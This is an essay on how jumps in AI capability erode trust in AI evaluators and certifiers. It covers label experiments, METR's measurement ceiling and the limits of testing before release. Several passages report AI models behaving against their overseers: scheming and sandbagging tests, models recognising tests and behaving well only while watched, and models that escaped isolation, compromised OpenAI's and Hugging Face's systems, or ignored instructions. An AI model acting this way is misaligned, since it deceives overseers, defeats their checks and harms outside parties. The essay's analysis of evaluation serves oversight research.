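# How jumps in AI capability affect public trust in the bodies that certify AI systems

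## Who certifies AI systems, and what is it to trust them?

Certifying artificial intelligence (AI) means checking AI models, products and companies on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. Few people who use a chatbot, or whose loan application passes through a scoring model, could tell whether the system is sound. They depend on organisations that can, such as a small nonprofit with access to unreleased models, a government institute, a committee that writes technical standards, a private inspection firm or a regulator with the power to fine. All of these count here as certifying bodies, because others rely on their judgement when deciding whether an AI system is acceptable. They differ greatly in what they check and what they are prepared to say afterwards, and several expressly refuse the title of certifier.

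### From a new model to a verdict

Before releasing a new general-purpose model, a company may run its own tests and invite outsiders to run others. In these tests, called evaluations, someone sets the system tasks and records what it can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams tested GPT-5 for long stretches of unsupervised work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests for sabotage, strategic deception and "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. Apollo, which specialises in evaluating such behaviour, compared the new model with OpenAI's recent ones and with versions saved before release.

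An audit usually reaches further, into how the company works. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) treats evaluation of the system as one of five kinds of audit. The other four cover the design of training, the terms of deployment, security, and the governance of the institutions involved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes close to this wider kind of audit. METR, a nonprofit, assessed companies rather than single models, in an exercise designed to be repeated at intervals regardless of the companies' release dates. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and supplied non-public information on how it used and monitored AI in-house. The companies also approved which of that information could be made public.

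A standard is a written set of requirements that evaluators and auditors can check against. To certify a product or a company, in the strict sense, is to compare it with the standard and state publicly that it met the requirements at the time of the check. Regulation is law that makes some of this compulsory and attaches penalties. In older industries, a legal duty leads to a standard, the standard to a test, and the test to a certificate that a buyer can ask to see. Much of this chain is missing for the company with the new model. It can collect many evaluations, but nobody can certify the model as safe because there is no agreed standard for doing so. The newest form of checking also lacks a standard. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors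 who work inside the company, it conceded that there were no standards for such work.

### Who does what in late 2026

The best-known evaluators work by agreement with the developers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes narrower roles at OpenAI. Apollo tests whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR studies alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models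 during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Because the developers choose their evaluators, there is a dispute over how independent the evaluators are.

Organisations such as METR publish findings but do not issue certificates. In a 2024 clarification, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described its work on these models as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements and without meaningful oversight. METR's access has grown since then, but it still describes its purpose as informing other people's decisions.

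Government institutes are just as careful about what they claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models, often before release. Its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says the results are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. Elsewhere AISI explains that the science is too young for an independent evaluation to provide confident assurance that a system is safe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) pointed out that companies had no obligation to heed either institute, and that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

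Standards bodies write requirements, and other organisations check whether they are met. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) publish joint standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI work. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards that will support the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

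Two other kinds of organisation issue certificates in the strict sense. Commercial certification firms check companies against ISO/IEC 42001. EU notified bodies, private organisations that a member state authorises to check products against EU law before sale, can certify some of the products that the AI Act classes as high-risk. If a manufacturer builds the new model into a diagnostic device, the device may need a notified body's certificate, which can last up to five years under the Act as adopted in 2024. Little of this work has started, because the European standards are late and the EU has postponed the duties that depend on them. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for the model itself. It can demand information, run evaluations and propose fines, but it does not certify models.

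| Body | Its part when a new model appears | What it issues |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | Test the model or examine the developer's safety work | Findings |
| AISI, CAISI | Test models on behalf of governments | Findings, some of them confidential |
| ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, NIST | Write standards and guidance | Documents, with no verdict on any product |
| Commercial certification firms | Check how a company manages its AI work | Certificates for the management system |
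| EU notified bodies | Check certain products that contain AI | Certificates for the product |
| EU AI Office | Supervises providers of general-purpose models | Requests, decisions and penalties |

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has policies, assigned responsibilities and risk reviews, but gives little information about what its newest model can do. Evaluators' findings provide much more information about the model, though they are not certification. Outsiders still tend to treat a published verdict from a respected evaluator as a kind of clearance, and METR wrote its clarification because people had confused it with an auditor. Apollo listed false confidence among the limitations of auditing as early as 2023. Because people rely on such verdicts much as they rely on formal certificates, "certificate" refers to both from here on, except where the strict sense matters.

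### What it means to trust a certifier

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used account of trust, which comes from management research. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. By this definition, trusting a certifying body means being willing to rely on its judgement without checking it oneself.

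Under this definition, neither cooperation nor predictability is enough for trust. A company may let an evaluator in without trusting it, simply because refusing would be embarrassing. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news. Everyone can predict what he will do, but nobody confides in him. An evaluator that always approved models would likewise be predictable without being trusted.

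"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) traces trust to a person's general readiness to trust and to three perceived qualities of the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so people may trust a gifted analyst with analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. For an evaluator of AI systems, ability depends on whether its tests would reveal what a new model can do. Benevolence depends on whether it aims to serve the public or the company that gives it access, and integrity on whether it would report a bad result as readily as a good one.

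An evaluator can lack one of these qualities and still have the others. An honest and public-spirited evaluator whose tests are out of date lacks only ability. If an evaluator has excellent tests but softens its findings to keep its access, it lacks integrity, and better tests will not fix that. People often treat these two problems as one when they argue about AI certifiers, although each needs a different remedy.

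Mayer and colleagues built their model for two identified parties, such as an employee and a manager. Most citizens have no such relationship with METR or a notified body, and many will never have heard of either. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) describes a situation closer to theirs. Modern life depends on what he calls expert systems, bodies of technical knowledge that shape houses, roads and aircraft and that a layperson cannot inspect. He climbs his own stairs without fear, although he knows very little about the architect's and builder's calculations. His reliance is partly "faith", but he also has practical grounds for it, because such systems generally work and regulatory agencies license machines and oversee aircraft manufacturers. These grounds do not remove the need for trust.

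A new AI model has almost no track record, unlike staircases, which have a long one, so trust in the model depends more on whoever examined it.

Whether the examiner deserves that reliance is a separate question, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes the two. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand (Excerpts from the Reith Lectures, 2002)*, O'Neill (2002) argues that trust is necessary because guarantees are always incomplete. Anyone who checks others must also be checked, and that includes auditors. In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she holds that audit should be linked with trust only insofar as it reveals who is trustworthy and who is not. She gives examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed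 it was more dangerous than the disease.

Trust in a certifying body is warranted when it matches how reliable the body is, so more trust is not always better, and a fall in trust may be a correction. Opinion polls can't settle which bodies deserve trust, because they record attitudes, which may not reflect the evidence. Support for stricter AI oversight in a poll also doesn't establish trust in the existing overseers, since a person can want stricter oversight and have no confidence in them.

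### The sanction of authority

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply Giddens's ideas to AI. They argue that earlier researchers imagined a user who chooses a system, weighs the evidence and decides whether to rely on it. The public can't do this, because people encounter AI inside other services, often without knowing it, and lack both the expertise to judge it and a realistic way to refuse it. Their distrust therefore puts little market pressure on companies. They can instead trust or distrust the whole arrangement of rules and enforcers around the technology, which Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution".

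That arrangement requires recognisable signs of what a trustworthy system is, norms whose breach brings visible sanctions, and authorities with the power to enforce them. Trust grows when people see the institution's representatives act on these, for instance by publicly withdrawing a harmful system or by displaying a certificate backed by a rigorous process. When companies award themselves many certificates, trust falls. Explanations of how a model works may also reduce trust, because they imply that ordinary people must do the judging. People instead need "the sanction of authority provided by suitably expert auditors". The argument also implies that if the public sees untrustworthy AI in use, it has grounds to conclude that the institution and its certifiers have failed, not just the developer.

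The arrangements of 2026 only partly meet these requirements. Expert examiners exist and some have remarkable access, but few can compel anything. Apollo wrote in 2023 that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* judged that AISI's voluntary approach was failing to provide adequate assurance and called for new statutory powers. If Knowles and Richards are right, adding evaluators without such powers should do little for public trust.

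O'Neill's lectures contain some evidence against the theory that visible policing produces trust. British schools, hospitals, universities and police forces went through about two decades of growing audit, inspection and published targets, while people reported less trust in them. This evidence is not decisive, because the audits may not have caused the decline. O'Neill herself doubts that polls show where people really place their trust, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. Her complaint is also specifically about accountability that rewards easily measured targets. She would replace it with informed, independent judgement by people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence, much like the expert auditor that Knowles and Richards describe.

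Their central claim is still plausible in a weaker form. Public trust in AI may depend largely on the bodies that police it, but more policing does not reliably bring more trust. The theory also assumes that auditors are expert enough to tell good systems from bad, which is reasonable when a technology changes slowly.

### When the technology moves faster than the checks

A capability shift is a change in what AI can do that is large and fast compared with the time needed to revise tests, rules and public understanding. The definition is relative because some of these take longer to revise than others. An evaluator may be able to write a new test within weeks, while a standards committee takes years to agree on a text, so the same model can leave the evaluator slightly behind and the standard far out of date. A small improvement over the previous model on last year's tests is not a capability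 shift, but the ability to complete work for which nobody has yet designed a test may well be one.

Governments had this danger in mind when they set up their institutes. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included the aim of keeping the country and the world from being caught "off guard" by progress in frontier AI. In December 2026, METR's home page listed a piece whose title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a capability shift undermines the evaluator's ability first. Its staff may be as honest and well-meaning as before, but the domain they were competent in has changed.

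The effect on trust depends on whose trust it is. Members of the public mostly hold broad attitudes, formed from news reports and their own encounters with AI, and seldom distinguish one evaluator from another. Because they can hardly opt out of AI, their behaviour reveals little about their trust, so researchers have to rely on what they say, which O'Neill regards as weak evidence.

Professional users of certificates, such as the hospital that buys a diagnostic device, the insurer that covers it and the investor who backs its maker, can read the findings or pay someone to do so. If they have doubts, they can ask for another test or buy elsewhere. O'Neill notes that the information in financial audits is often meant for readers with some professional competence, and that systems of accountability commonly fail to give anyone else usable evidence. A carefully qualified verdict may therefore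 reassure a hospital's purchasing department without meaning anything to a patient.

The third audience is other regulators. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office, and governments use AISI's evaluations as evidence when deciding whether to intervene. A regulator that loses faith in another body's work can repeat the tests itself or stop recognising the results, and may do so long before polls show a change. Authority loss is a lasting fall in the willingness of any of these audiences to act on what a body says. It can begin among officials or buyers without the public noticing, or among the public after an incident that specialists do not blame on the certifier.

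## Does a certificate make people trust AI more, and does it matter who issues it?

Knowles and Richards argued that the public needs the approval of expert auditors more than it needs explanations of how AI works. Several researchers have since tested part of this claim by describing an AI system to people, with or without a certification label (a mark showing that a product holds a certificate), and asking how much they would trust it. A favourable label raised trust in every experiment, though by very different amounts. Who issues the label also seems to matter, but less than people's stated opinions about companies and governments would suggest.

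### The first test

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, had developed it for digital services in general. Auditors check a service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A service that passes keeps the label for three years, with two audits during that time.

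The researchers interviewed 12 people at length, then surveyed 302 others who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the label and asked participants to rate both again as if the systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. The gains in trust and willingness to use the systems were small to medium, ranging from 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations.

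This design probably overstates the label's effect. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing the label, so part of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The label's owner also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although the researchers state that they alone designed and analysed the study.

Some interviewees raised a more serious problem. The label did not show how accurate a system was, and they warned that it could encourage "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Median trust still rose in all six scenarios, including medical diagnosis, where a patient would presumably want to know how often the diagnoses are right.

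### Labelled and unlabelled systems side by side

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, *Psychology and Marketing*, September 2026) supplied the missing comparison group. Its three experiments measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent, which corresponds to ability in Mayer and colleagues' model. Affective trust covers benevolence and integrity.

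In the first experiment, 128 people recruited through social media imagined applying to a company that screens candidates with "MyJob", a fictional AI system. Those who saw a label scored 0.95 points higher on cognitive trust and 0.84 points higher on affective trust than those who did not. The second experiment, with 232 people, used the same label and fictional system, and the gains were 2.06 and 1.53 points. A fuller label, which listed seven principles of trustworthy AI drawn up by an EU expert group, produced gains of 2.63 and 1.97 points. It is unclear why the same label raised trust about twice as much in the second experiment. Both experiments used convenience samples with an average age of about 28, so their results are not safe estimates for the general public.

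The third experiment deserves more weight because its 846 participants were recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Average cognitive trust was 5.06 with the fuller label and 4.27 without it, and average affective trust was 4.69 with it and 3.75 without it. Both differences are at least two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the effect was still fairly large in this better sample.

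The label's effect on trust did not detectably differ between systems that judged job applications and systems that recommended songs. Scharowski and colleagues had found larger gains for high-stakes systems, but trust in their low-stakes systems started high and had less room to rise. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use the label as a shortcut and assume the certifier has already taken the risks into account. If that is right, the public relies on certifiers to be stricter about medical software than about music recommenders, and would not notice if they applied the same standard to both.

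Each participant in the third experiment also rated a second system, which never had a label. People who also saw a labelled system gave the second one 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 from people who saw no labelled system. Their intention to use it was lower by a similar amount, but their affective trust did not reliably differ. The second system was the same for both groups, so the label on the other system caused the drop, which was modest at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

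This penalty may be fair to a system that failed its examination, but it is less fair to one that nobody has examined yet, and de Almeida and colleagues warn that slow or biased certification would make the problem worse. A new AI model could be penalised because it arrived before the certifiers were ready, even if it were safer than the certified model it replaced. However, the penalty could be smaller where buyers have to notice the missing label themselves. The researchers told participants outright that the second system "has not received a certification label", which few sellers would volunteer.

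### Labels that can also lower trust

An ordinary certification label is either present or absent. If it is absent, the product may have failed certification, or its maker may never have applied. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded, traffic-light alternative, with red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high. The 100 participants, German speakers living in Germany or Austria, rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some of the products had no label.

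Trust, acceptance and the intention to use the product all rose with each step from red to green, and participants were willing to pay more for a higher grade. Pfeuffer reports the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A value above 3 counted as conclusive, and the value for trust had 232 digits. That leaves no reasonable doubt that participants responded to the colours, but a Bayes factor does not measure the size of the effect. Advertising slogans made no difference, and a product's grade did not affect opinions of its brand, at least after a single exposure.

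Unlabelled products got middling trust, about the same as products with a yellow light. That is too much trust for a bad product and too little for a good one. This result can be right even though de Almeida and colleagues found a penalty for unlabelled products. Pfeuffer's participants knew that some products had earned a red light, and a product with no light might well be better than those. With a yes-or-no label, no product is marked as worse than an unlabelled one.

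Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, which matters more for certifiers than the main result. Pfeuffer told participants that the colours reflected seven EU criteria for trustworthy AI, but not how the criteria combined into one grade or where the thresholds lay, and no such thresholds existed. An earlier experiment by Pfeuffer had produced the same pattern with a label that covered only data security and privacy. Pfeuffer tentatively concludes that such labels work whatever their exact criteria.

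Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. This was sensible, since they had nothing else to go on, but it means that better public education about AI could increase a label's influence without making anyone more critical of it.

### Who should do the certifying?

When Scharowski and colleagues asked their survey participants who should award such a label, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Interviewees said that auditors should have no financial ties to the firms they examine.

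Blösser and Weihrauch (2024) tested this preference in an experiment, published in the *European Journal of Marketing* as *A consumer perspective of AI certification*. They divided a representative UK sample of 404 people into four groups, and each group read about one kind of certifier: a government institution, an NGO, a commercial third party, or the company itself declaring that it met an industry standard. All four groups read that the certifier would apply the same international rules. Participants then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how much they approved of this certifier for eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to reading medical scans.

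The government scored 4.79, the NGO 4.47, the commercial third party 4.19 and self-declaration 4.17. Only the government's lead over the last two was statistically reliable. When the researchers combined the groups, non-profit certifiers scored 4.63 and for-profit ones 4.18, a gap of just under 0.3 standard deviations. The preference for government appeared in health and safety but not in finance or social services. Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly because trust in government was low there by European standards, so the result probably doesn't reflect unusually high trust in government.

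The gap is much narrower than the open answers in the Swiss survey suggest. Hardly anyone names a company when asked for an ideal certifier, but people on average slightly approve of a commercial certifier when they are given no alternative. The second situation is closer to real life, since buyers rarely get to choose who certified a product.

In Blösser and Weihrauch's experiment, participants approved of an outside commercial auditor no more than of a company certifying itself. This seems at odds with Knowles and Richards, who expected self-awarded certificates to reduce trust. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that participants did not fully understand the difference, and may have imagined that a company declaring its own compliance has something like an internal ethics board. If the public can't tell the two apart, a commercial firm's independence does little to win public approval, though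 it may still improve the check. This would apply to the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It is less clear how the result applies to EU notified bodies, because the experiment had no category for private certifiers with a state mandate. The experiment also measured approval of a certifier, which is not quite the same as trust in its verdict.

### A preference for safety, and a weaker one for government

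The largest of these studies, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is about rules rather than certificates. It uses a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of proposals at random to measure how much each feature affects people's choices. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

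Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, while government authorship raised it by only 2.9. People chose the first of the two proposals 56% of the time, and this 12-point lead over the second was about four times as large as the preference for government. Because the researchers randomised the features, the effect of order does not distort the averages, but it shows that many people had only weak views on who should be in charge. The preference for government also varied by country.

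| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |

The figures are differences in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those too small to distinguish from zero at the 5% level. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government but hardly any for safety, so a preference for one does not always come with a preference for the other. Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace, but favoured government for AI in policing and warfare.

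Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's confidence in their own government did not predict whether they wanted AI regulated, but those with more confidence more strongly preferred that government rather than firms write the rules. They did not offer an independent evaluator or a standards body as an option, so their results cannot show whether people would prefer one to either a ministry or a technology company.

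### Why a label that always works is a problem

None of these studies varies what the AI system can do or tests how people react when a certifier fails. The abilities of "MyJob" are described in the same vague terms with and without the label, and no participant is later told that a certified system turned down qualified applicants. Most of the certifiers are invented or generic. Scharowski and colleagues took both of their measurements within a single 15-minute survey, and the other label experiments recorded first impressions. These studies therefore cannot show how long the extra trust lasts or how people revise it after a surprise.

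The participants were also members of the public to whom the researchers had just explained the label. A shopper may not notice the label, and a hospital's purchasing department may ask to see the report behind it. The experiments therefore support only the fairly narrow conclusion that people trust an unfamiliar AI system more when they learn that someone has certified it and know little else about it.

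An accurate label can help some people who distrust systems that would serve them well, because it gives them the auditor's conclusion in a form they can use. But people in these experiments responded to the statement that experts had approved the system, not to the label's accuracy, since in most of the experiments no one had checked the system. They would presumably have responded the same way if the experts had used a useless test.

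A certificate can become much less reliable without looking any different, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI systems are sound, and that a certifier's test passes 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The certifier will approve 76 sound systems and 2 unsound ones, so 97% of certified systems will be sound. Now suppose that the unsound systems change in a way the test does not detect, and 90% of them pass. The certifier will approve 76 sound systems and 18 unsound ones, so only 81% of certified systems will be sound, barely more than the 80% of all systems that are. Nothing in these experiments suggests that buyers would trust the certificate any less.

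Because of the spillover effect, a label that no longer separates good systems from bad still draws people away from unlabelled products, some of which may be safer. Developers also have little commercial reason to pay for a strict check if a lax one raises public trust just as much, unless professional buyers or regulators can tell the difference.

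## How can a jump in AI capability undermine a certificate?

A jump in capability can make a certificate less reliable in four ways. The new system may be too capable for the test to measure, or it may behave differently in the test than in use. The developer may also change the system after the check, or release its successor before the check is finished.

### The test runs out of range

METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of progress in AI, ran into this problem in spring 2026. It measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks the system can complete, where length is the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that the system will succeed half the time. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour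 horizon does not mean that the system works unattended for two hours.

To estimate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses expert estimates or similar substitutes for tasks without reliable timings. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, and staff review any runs in which the system may have cheated. Finally, it fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which in its usual form is

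P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

An evaluator can estimate the horizon h precisely only if the system fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That was double the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent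 acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

METR tested an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in March 2026 and estimated an even longer horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The longest tasks the model has an even chance of completing might therefore take a person anywhere from one long working day to more than a working week. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR had very few results at the upper end. METR called measurements in this range "unstable" and stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

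METR had reached its measurement ceiling, the level of ability above which a test can no longer tell systems apart. METR believed its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but the ceiling is a serious problem for certification. To clear a model as too weak to do some kind of harm, a certifying body needs an upper limit on the model's ability. A result of "at least 16 hours" gives only a lower limit, which can justify a warning but not that kind of clearance.

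Single scores are uncertain for other reasons too. METR (2026) noted in March that most reasonable changes to its statistical model would lower the 50% horizons of recent systems. A blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in horizon also aren't equally difficult. Using the same 228 tasks, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The general trend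 is therefore more reliable than any one model's score, which is a bigger problem for certification than for forecasting because a certificate covers one model.

Mythos Preview was still the newest entry on METR's public page in August 2026. METR published its next set of results on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Evaluators therefore can't yet rely on models to write the harder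 tests.

### The test stops predicting behaviour

Even if a test is hard enough, evaluators may learn little from it about how a system behaves outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In the same report, Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of interacting systems, because each step adds sources of variation.

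Tests of ability can err in either direction, but they often make models look better than they are at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Yet METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, had a 50% chance of completing 12-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

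METR's method explains part of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the people it times are new to the work and therefore slower than insiders. But the same pattern appears in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Overestimating a model's ability is fairly harmless when the question is whether it can do damage, but could be dangerous when a hospital reads a high score as proof that a system will do its job.

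Evaluation awareness makes tests of how a model tends to behave more likely to err in the reassuring direction. Apollo Research (2026) describes it as the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt behaviour accordingly. A system with this ability that was also capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently afterwards. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo shows that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. Such a model may appear less capable or more cooperative than it is.

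An AI model that can recognise a test may behave well only while it is being tested. Regulators met a similar problem with Volkswagen's software, which recognised emissions tests, but engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model can develop the ability without anyone intending it. A model may also recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. An evaluator who sees good behaviour therefore can't tell from the test alone whether the model would behave the same way in use. More capable models are also likely to be better at recognising tests, so test results may become weaker evidence as the consequences of a mistaken certificate become more serious.

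### The certificate covers one version

Car makers run crash tests and toy makers check for choking hazards before selling a product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before sale suits products whose main risk is to the consumer. An AI model can also do harm while still inside the company developing it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, several of the company's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main cause was an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*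 adds that the Hugging Face database contained answers to the test. A day before reporting this incident, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored instructions and published its benchmark results online. The public had no access to any of these models, so even a rigorous check of a released version would not have produced a certificate that covered them.

On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved at the end of training, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concluded from such cases that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators. In a longer argument for examining training itself, Apollo responds to the objection that developers must protect their secrets by suggesting that an independent reviewer could inspect the sensitive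 material and publish only the conclusion. It adds that outside specialists could apply what they learn at one developer to others if such reviews become normal practice.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does this kind of work. ITPro reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give it selected unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. But OpenAI's own account supports Apollo's main factual claim, that the harm came from a model that was never released. It is less clear that employee-level access is the right remedy, because a developer could also have outsiders test earlier versions at set points, or restrict what it does with unreleased models. Apollo's case for such access is stronger for finding out how a bad tendency developed during training, because a test of one saved version can't show that.

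The system can also change after release. AISI suggests testing again when a developer connects a model to new tools such as web search, fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a particular field, or lets it work with longer texts. It also suggests retesting after outside advances that let users get more out of a model, even if the developer hasn't changed it. The safeguards around a model can change too. AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 showed that even at release, an evaluator may not know which version its findings cover.

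### The check takes too long

METR needs at least one to two weeks to produce a time-horizon estimate. All the runs could in theory be done in about a day, but the testing software breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to review suspicious runs. This timeline assumes that the test already exists and that METR already has access to the model. METR does not promise to test every important model, and those it listed as unmeasured included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

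An evaluator that starts on release day will report after people have begun using the model. One that starts earlier has only as much time as the developer allows, and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, had to work within a shortened test period. Either way, the evaluator has to choose between being thorough and finishing in time to affect the decision.

The pace of development has made this choice harder. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.) METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Economists cited by Naam think that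 higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. The speed matters more to a certifying body than the cause, because if progress is twice as fast and a check takes as many weeks as before, the technology changes twice as much during the check.

A late result can still lead a developer to withdraw a model. It may also be a fair guide to the next model if the two are similar, but it is a poor guide after a jump in capability.

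### What a pass is worth

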